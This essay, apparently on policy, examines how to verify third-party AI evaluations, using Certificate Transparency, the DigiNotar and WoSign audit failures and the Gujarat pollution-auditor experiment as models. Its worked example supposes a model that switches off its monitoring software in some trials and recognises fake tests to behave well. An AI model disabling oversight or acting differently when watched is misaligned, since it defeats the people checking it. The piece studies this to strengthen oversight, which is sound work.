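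Beshane lists several limits of the system. It doesn't prove that a model or program ran, because a signature shows only that the holder of a key signed a statement. The operator can leave out records before signing a tree, and can show different histories to different people unless they compare what they received or an outside witness keeps a copy. These are the weaknesses of a CT log without gossip, plus the problem of events that never reach the log. In CT, browsers reduce the last problem by rejecting certificates without SCTs. Readers of AI evaluations could similarly ignore results without a log entry, but this would not reveal runs that the evaluator chose not to report.

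There does not seem to be a public log of AI evaluations in regular use that works like CT.

### A reported 2% that should be 20%

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model switches off the software that monitors it in 2% of trials, when the correct figure for the released model in realistic conditions is 20%. This could happen in several ways, and different checks catch different ones.

| Cause of the error | Second reader | Repeated test | Planted faults | Attestation and log |
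|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified score | Yes, with genuine transcripts | Yes | No | Yes, if the grading is attested |
| Swapped model | Probably not | Only with the released model | No | Yes, if customers can check the same commitment |
| Omitted runs | Only if the record shows gaps | Yes | No | Only if the evaluator registers all runs beforehand |
| Badly chosen test | Perhaps | Only if the second team changes the test | Perhaps | No |

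In the simplest case, the evaluator ran 500 trials, saw the behaviour in 100 and reported 10. A second reader who picks 50 transcripts at random should find about ten cases, rather than the one expected from the reported rate of 2%. If the evaluator has also forged the transcripts, a second team can run 50 new trials and treat four or more cases as a contradiction. If the true rate is 20%, the team has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least four. If the reported 2% is correct, the chance of a false accusation is only 1.8%. An attested grading program would have signed the correct count of 100, and the evaluator could not have changed it without invalidating the signature.

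In another case, the developer gave the evaluator a more cautious version than the one it released. The transcripts are genuine and the score of 2% is correct for that version, so a second reader will probably find nothing wrong. A second team that gets its model from the developer before release might receive the same version and confirm a score that is wrong for the released model. Once the model is on sale, the team can test the version that customers use. The statistical identity tests might also show a difference between the two versions. A cryptographic proof would establish whether they differ if it let customers check that their replies came from the model the evaluator tested.

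Omitted runs are harder to detect. If the evaluator keeps all 400 clean trials but deletes 92 of the 100 bad ones, 8 of the remaining 408 are bad, which is again about 2%. Every remaining transcript is genuine and can have a valid attestation and a place in the log. A second team's new trials would expose the error, which the records alone would not show.

The log could help if the evaluator had to register the test before starting it, with a number for each of the 500 planned runs. Readers would then see that 92 numbers had no result. They could count every missing run as bad until the evaluator explained it, which would give 100 bad runs out of 500, or 20%. Anthropic did the opposite with the missing answer in its survey. Some runs crash for innocent reasons, so the evaluator would have to publish the crashed runs as well.

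The evaluator could still try versions of the test in private and register one only after it gave a good result. The developer's server could make this harder by issuing a numbered, signed receipt for each request, because unexplained gaps in the numbers would reveal the private trials. But if the developer and evaluator both wanted a low figure, they could agree not to record those requests.

Omissions can also be accidental, as when Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts. A log could have proved that nobody had altered the transcripts the search found, but without a full list to compare them with, it would not have shown that others were missing.

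Attestations and logs can all be correct even when the test is badly chosen. Suppose the monitoring software in the test is so obviously fake that the model usually recognises the test and leaves the software alone. The evaluator runs 500 trials on the right model, counts correctly, publishes everything, and reports that the model switched off monitoring in 2% of trials. A careful reader might notice the problem if the model mentions the fake software in its written reasoning. A second team that repeats the test exactly will get 2% again, but a team that uses more realistic software may get 20%. The evaluator could also try the test on a model trained to switch off monitoring in realistic conditions. If that model also scores only 2%, the test is too weak to detect the behaviour.

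## Accreditation, inspection and pay

Repeating a test or planting a fault improves evaluators' work only if somebody has the right to do it and can act on the result. Nobody has that authority over CT monitors, but CAs have long been under a system of this kind. A CA that wants browsers to trust it must hire an outside firm to audit it, and a browser maker can refuse to accept a firm's audits. These firms, which are separate from CT's log auditors, review the CA's procedures, test a sample of its transactions, and give an opinion on whether it meets published standards.

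### What the audits said about DigiNotar

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) audited DigiNotar, the CA whose stolen certificates exposed users in Iran in 2011. In *Independent Auditors' Report* (De Bruijn, 2008), PwC gave the opinion that DigiNotar's management had fairly described its controls as effective, including those that protected its keys. The only exception was that DigiNotar had left a field for the type of business out of its certificates. PwC also warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that its conclusions might not hold in later periods.

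On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers certified that DigiNotar's management system met two European standards for CAs (*Certificate*, 2010). The certificate was valid for three years, subject to a yearly check.

An intruder reached DigiNotar's web servers less than eight months later, on 17 June 2011. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated the attack for the security firm Fox-IT and reported in *Black Tulip* that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that ran CAs. Most of the logs were on those same servers and had been tampered with, so a lack of suspicious entries was no evidence that nothing had happened.

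The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of certificates for legally binding electronic signatures. The trustee in DigiNotar's bankruptcy objected. In its decision on the objection, OPTA's *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012), the regulator relied on three weaknesses in combination:

- All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers with shared accounts.
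- A single username and password gave access to all of them.
- The password was weak.

The trustee argued that the audits had never identified the single domain as a problem. OPTA answered that a security measure is not shown to be adequate just because an audit doesn't mention it. Under Dutch rules, a CA that met the European standard was presumed to meet most of the legal requirements, but OPTA considered the facts serious enough to overturn that presumption.

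Readers of PwC's clean opinion couldn't tell whether the auditors had checked the servers' passwords and been satisfied or hadn't checked them. A monitor's report that it found nothing has the same weakness.

The trustee also complained that the interim report by Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, was not independent because DigiNotar had hired Fox-IT. OPTA saw no sign of bias, and added that any bias would at most have made the report too kind to DigiNotar. By the same reasoning, if an AI evaluator depends on a developer, its unfavourable findings about that developer are more credible than its favourable ones.

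### What Mozilla could find out

Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on a Mozilla mailing list whether Mozilla would continue to accept PwC's audits. Kathleen Wilson, who kept Mozilla's list of trusted CAs, answered "TBD". Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, saw three possible explanations for the failure:

- The audit standards were so weak that a CA with major flaws could pass.
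- DigiNotar had lied to PwC or hidden something.
- PwC had done a bad job.

Only the third would justify punishing PwC. People outside the two companies had seen only audit statements of one or two pages, so they couldn't tell which was correct. An employee of another CA said its own audits under the European standards produced reports of 50 to 80 pages, but browser users never saw them.

Lucas Adamski proposed suspending an auditor for six months the first time a CA it had approved was compromised, for twelve months the second time and for life the third. This would give auditors a strong reason to look harder, but it would also punish a careful auditor whose client had hidden a flaw, and might lead good firms to avoid risky clients.

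Florian Weimer suggested instead that Mozilla make CAs publish every certificate they issued, so that the operators of important websites could look for suspicious ones. Eddy Nigg of the CA StartCom doubted that CAs would agree to reveal their customers. CT has since achieved much of what Weimer wanted, and in 2016 the published certificates helped expose misconduct at a CA that had passed its audits.

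### Why Mozilla rejected an auditor

That CA was WoSign, a Chinese company that had bought StartCom without telling Mozilla. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would stop trusting new certificates from both. It also announced that Mozilla would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, but gave no reason.

A later entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, wthayer's *Ernst & Young Hong Kong*, attributes the decision to the WoSign investigation. According to SecurityWeek, the firm had failed to catch several violations of the industry's Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for CAs. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes what the auditors missed or should have noticed:

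- In April 2015, all or most of WoSign's certificates had wrong or missing policy identifiers, among other faults. Google remarked that a competent auditor should have caught many of these problems.
- Until that month, applicants could choose any port on a server to prove that they controlled a domain. A researcher used this to get a certificate for a university. The next audit report did not mention the flaw.
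- In June 2015, an applicant could add other people's domains to a request after WoSign had checked it. One applicant obtained a certificate for github.com. The next audit report did not mention this either.
- In 2016, a WoSign server seemed to be running software from December 2011. Mozilla would have expected the auditors to notice such outdated software.

The audit did report some problems, including 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers and 1,132 that relied on an outdated hash function for longer than the rules recommended. WoSign itself had told the auditors about the 1,132. Mozilla holds that a CA must disclose its problems and that auditors are not responsible for discovering them. WoSign thought the two flaws in its checks were too technical for most auditors to find. If both are right, an audit offers little protection against a CA that doesn't disclose its problems.

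The most serious charge was that WoSign had falsified dates. From January 2016, the industry banned new certificates that used the outdated SHA-1 hash function, and browsers planned to block them. WoSign issued about 67 such certificates after the deadline and dated them December 2015. CT supplied proof for three of them. One was dated 20 December but contained an SCT that a log had signed on 18 January, so WoSign must have signed the certificate at least 29 days after the stated date.

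### Hired auditors and AI evaluators

CA auditors resemble AI evaluators more than monitors do. The company they examine chooses them, lets them in and supplies much of their information. They look at things that are in no public record, such as passwords and internal procedures, and the public usually gets a summary. Money matters less in some AI evaluations. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5.2 without pay. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to invite it back.

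Most of the differences between CA auditors and AI evaluators leave the evaluators in a worse position. CA auditors have detailed written standards, so Google could point to specific rules that WoSign's certificates broke. AI evaluators often have to decide for themselves what counts as a dangerous result. CA auditors also answer to someone other than their client. When Mozilla rejects an auditor, the CAs that used it have to find another or lose Firefox's users. No organisation has comparable power to decide which AI evaluators' reports are accepted.

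WoSign's certificates were public, so Google and others could compare them with what the auditors had reported. People can test a released AI model in a similar way. They can't do this for a model that a company uses only internally, so a poor evaluation of it could remain undiscovered for much longer.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make hired auditors more honest comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

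The rules for these auditors looked strict. Each four-person team needed specified degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. It could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

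The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
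4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without using the results to pay or punish anyone.

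Under the old system, false reporting was common. About 84% of the readings auditors reported were within the legal limit, but only 56% of the repeated readings were. For soot and other particles in the air, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. If factories had been controlling their emissions to stay just inside the law, the repeated readings would have clustered there too, so the auditors had evidently been making up numbers that would not attract attention.

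The new system, which changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, reduced the gap between reported and actual compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories in the new one. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper does not fully support that description.

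The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

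The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think those readings were genuine, since the factories had a record of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show what random assignment, central payment or repeated readings would achieve alone. Testing each part separately would have required many more factories. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work by themselves:

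- With higher pay but no checks, auditors could keep the extra money and continue to invent readings.
- With checks but no random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because factories would choose them for it.
- With random assignment but a fee below the cost of the work, auditors would still have to skip measurements.

Two findings give some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. In factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also reported more accurately. But the researchers randomised neither the start of the bonus nor the repeat readings, so other changes at the same time might explain these results.

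Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Why a model is harder to recheck

A college in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's work by sampling the same pipe with the same equipment and comparing the result with a legal limit. Pollution varied from day to day, so a single difference between their readings proved little, but readings that were always lower than the college's suggested that the auditor was understating pollution.

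A disagreement between two AI evaluators is harder to interpret. If the second used better prompts and found a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first might have been dishonest, careless or just less inventive, and there would be no reference value to show which. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could therefore reward evaluators for agreeing with the second team, even when both were wrong.

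Factories also knew audit dates in advance, so they could prepare by running their filters that day and switching them off afterwards. The colleges dealt with this by arriving unannounced. That approach is less likely to work for an evaluator testing a model that can identify tests from their content.

The number of audits also matters. If a regulator rechecks each report with a probability of 20%, the chance that it rechecks at least one of k false reports is

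1 − 0.8^k

An auditor who filed false reports on 15 factories in a year, the maximum for one team, would have about a 96% chance of being rechecked at least once. An AI evaluator who filed three misleading reports would have a 49% chance. Because so few evaluations of the most advanced models are done each year, a regulator would probably have to recheck most of them. That would be expensive but would involve far fewer visits than in Gujarat.

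Random assignment is also less useful in a small field. Gujarat's experiment had 42 auditing firms in its first year, but if only two organisations can test a particular AI risk, the developer already knows who its evaluator might be, and both have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Central payment would be easier to copy. Developers could pay a fixed charge into a fund, and someone else could choose and pay the evaluator.

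### Rules and proposals for AI evaluators

The existing rules and the main proposals differ most in who decides whether an evaluator is good enough:

| Arrangement | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Auditor of auditors" | Proposed in January 2026 | A non-profit body with standards approved by government |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary standard, published in July 2025 | National accreditation bodies |
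| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, published in July 2025 | At first, the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in effect since January 2026 | Nobody |
| Licensed verification organisations | Proposed, including in a California bill of 2025 | A public licensing authority |

The first of these comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much evaluators took on trust. At AAL-1, evaluators rely heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and covers the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

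A label like this might have helped readers of PwC's letter about DigiNotar, which was an opinion on a statement by DigiNotar's own management. But a level describes the depth of an assessment, and readers can infer little from it about the assessors' skill. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and a body that could withdraw accreditation.

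Brundage and colleagues model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It decides who may audit, investigates failures and imposes fines. But Duflo and colleagues point out that the reform did not change the basic incentive, because companies still hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but it was not adopted. Copying only the board for AI would leave out most of what changed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues do separately call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators.

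ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. National accreditation bodies can already use it to assess those firms. However, the firms certify only a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. A company can have all of these in order and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody found. PwC's 2010 certificate for DigiNotar also covered a management system.

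The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to testing the models. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to use "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security.

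The code exempts a developer from using an outside evaluator if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. A developer is also exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. The Commission can question these decisions, but no separate body licenses evaluators beforehand.

US state law has mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved before a release. It doesn't require an outside evaluation or set qualifications for evaluators, so a developer could comply by hiring a weak evaluator and disclosing the evaluator's involvement. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a broadly similar approach.

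Under the licensing proposals, a government would set the goals and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. The non-profit Fathom promotes this idea under the name "independent verification organisations". California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve such organisations and given some protection in lawsuits to the developers they certified. The bill did not pass that year. The legal protection would give developers a reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient licensed organisation, unless someone else chose the organisation for them.

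### Capture and box-ticking

An authority over evaluators could come to serve their interests. Most experts on advanced AI have worked for the developers or the evaluators, and the authority would have to hire some of them. In the DigiNotar discussion, a former auditor expected that if another auditing firm reviewed PwC's work, the two firms would cooperate to limit the damage to their industry.

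Gujarat reduced this problem by using colleges that audited a different class of factory and so never competed for the same work. An AI authority could ask universities or institutes in other countries to do the rechecks. If the authority published its reasons for each decision, outsiders could at least see when it treated a serious failure lightly.

Even an honest authority could create a common cause of failure by requiring every evaluator to use the same method. If a licence depended on running a particular benchmark, a fault like those in SWE-bench Verified would affect every licensed evaluator. The authority could avoid this by letting evaluators choose their own methods and testing whether they find planted faults.

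Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing AI could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The one fault reported in PwC's 2008 letter was a missing field, which is easy to find with a checklist. The letter doesn't show that PwC overlooked the shared password, because it covered an earlier period. But standards tend to favour what is easy to check, which for AI would mean documents and procedures.

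The obvious remedy is to check an evaluator's credentials less and its results more. Gujarat's rules on auditors' degrees, renewals and rotation were in force throughout, yet about three in ten readings were falsely reported as legal. The reform kept these rules and changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

### Outsiders and scarce experts

Licensing might also exclude people who find problems by accident or out of curiosity. The applicant who discovered WoSign's worst flaw wanted a certificate for med.ucf.edu but also typed www.ucf.edu by mistake, and WoSign approved both.

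A licence could be compulsory only for work that involves secret information, dangerous tests or unreleased models, and anyone could still test public models without one. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research if researchers follow established best practices. That condition would have to be easy to meet, or it would in effect be a licence requirement.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. A strict standard could leave developers with nobody to hire, and under the EU code they could then proceed without an outside evaluator. Higher pay would probably help. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, partly because of the fee. But those auditors were already certified, whereas few people know how to test whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form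 consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do themselves, which would let more evaluations use the existing experts but wouldn't increase their number.

The shortage also weakens an authority's main threat, which is to withdraw an evaluator's licence. Mozilla could reject Ernst & Young Hong Kong because CAs had other auditors. If only two organisations could test for a serious risk, a regulator might reasonably hesitate to withdraw either one's licence, and the evaluators would know that. An authority that checks evaluators therefore still needs enough of them that it can remove one.
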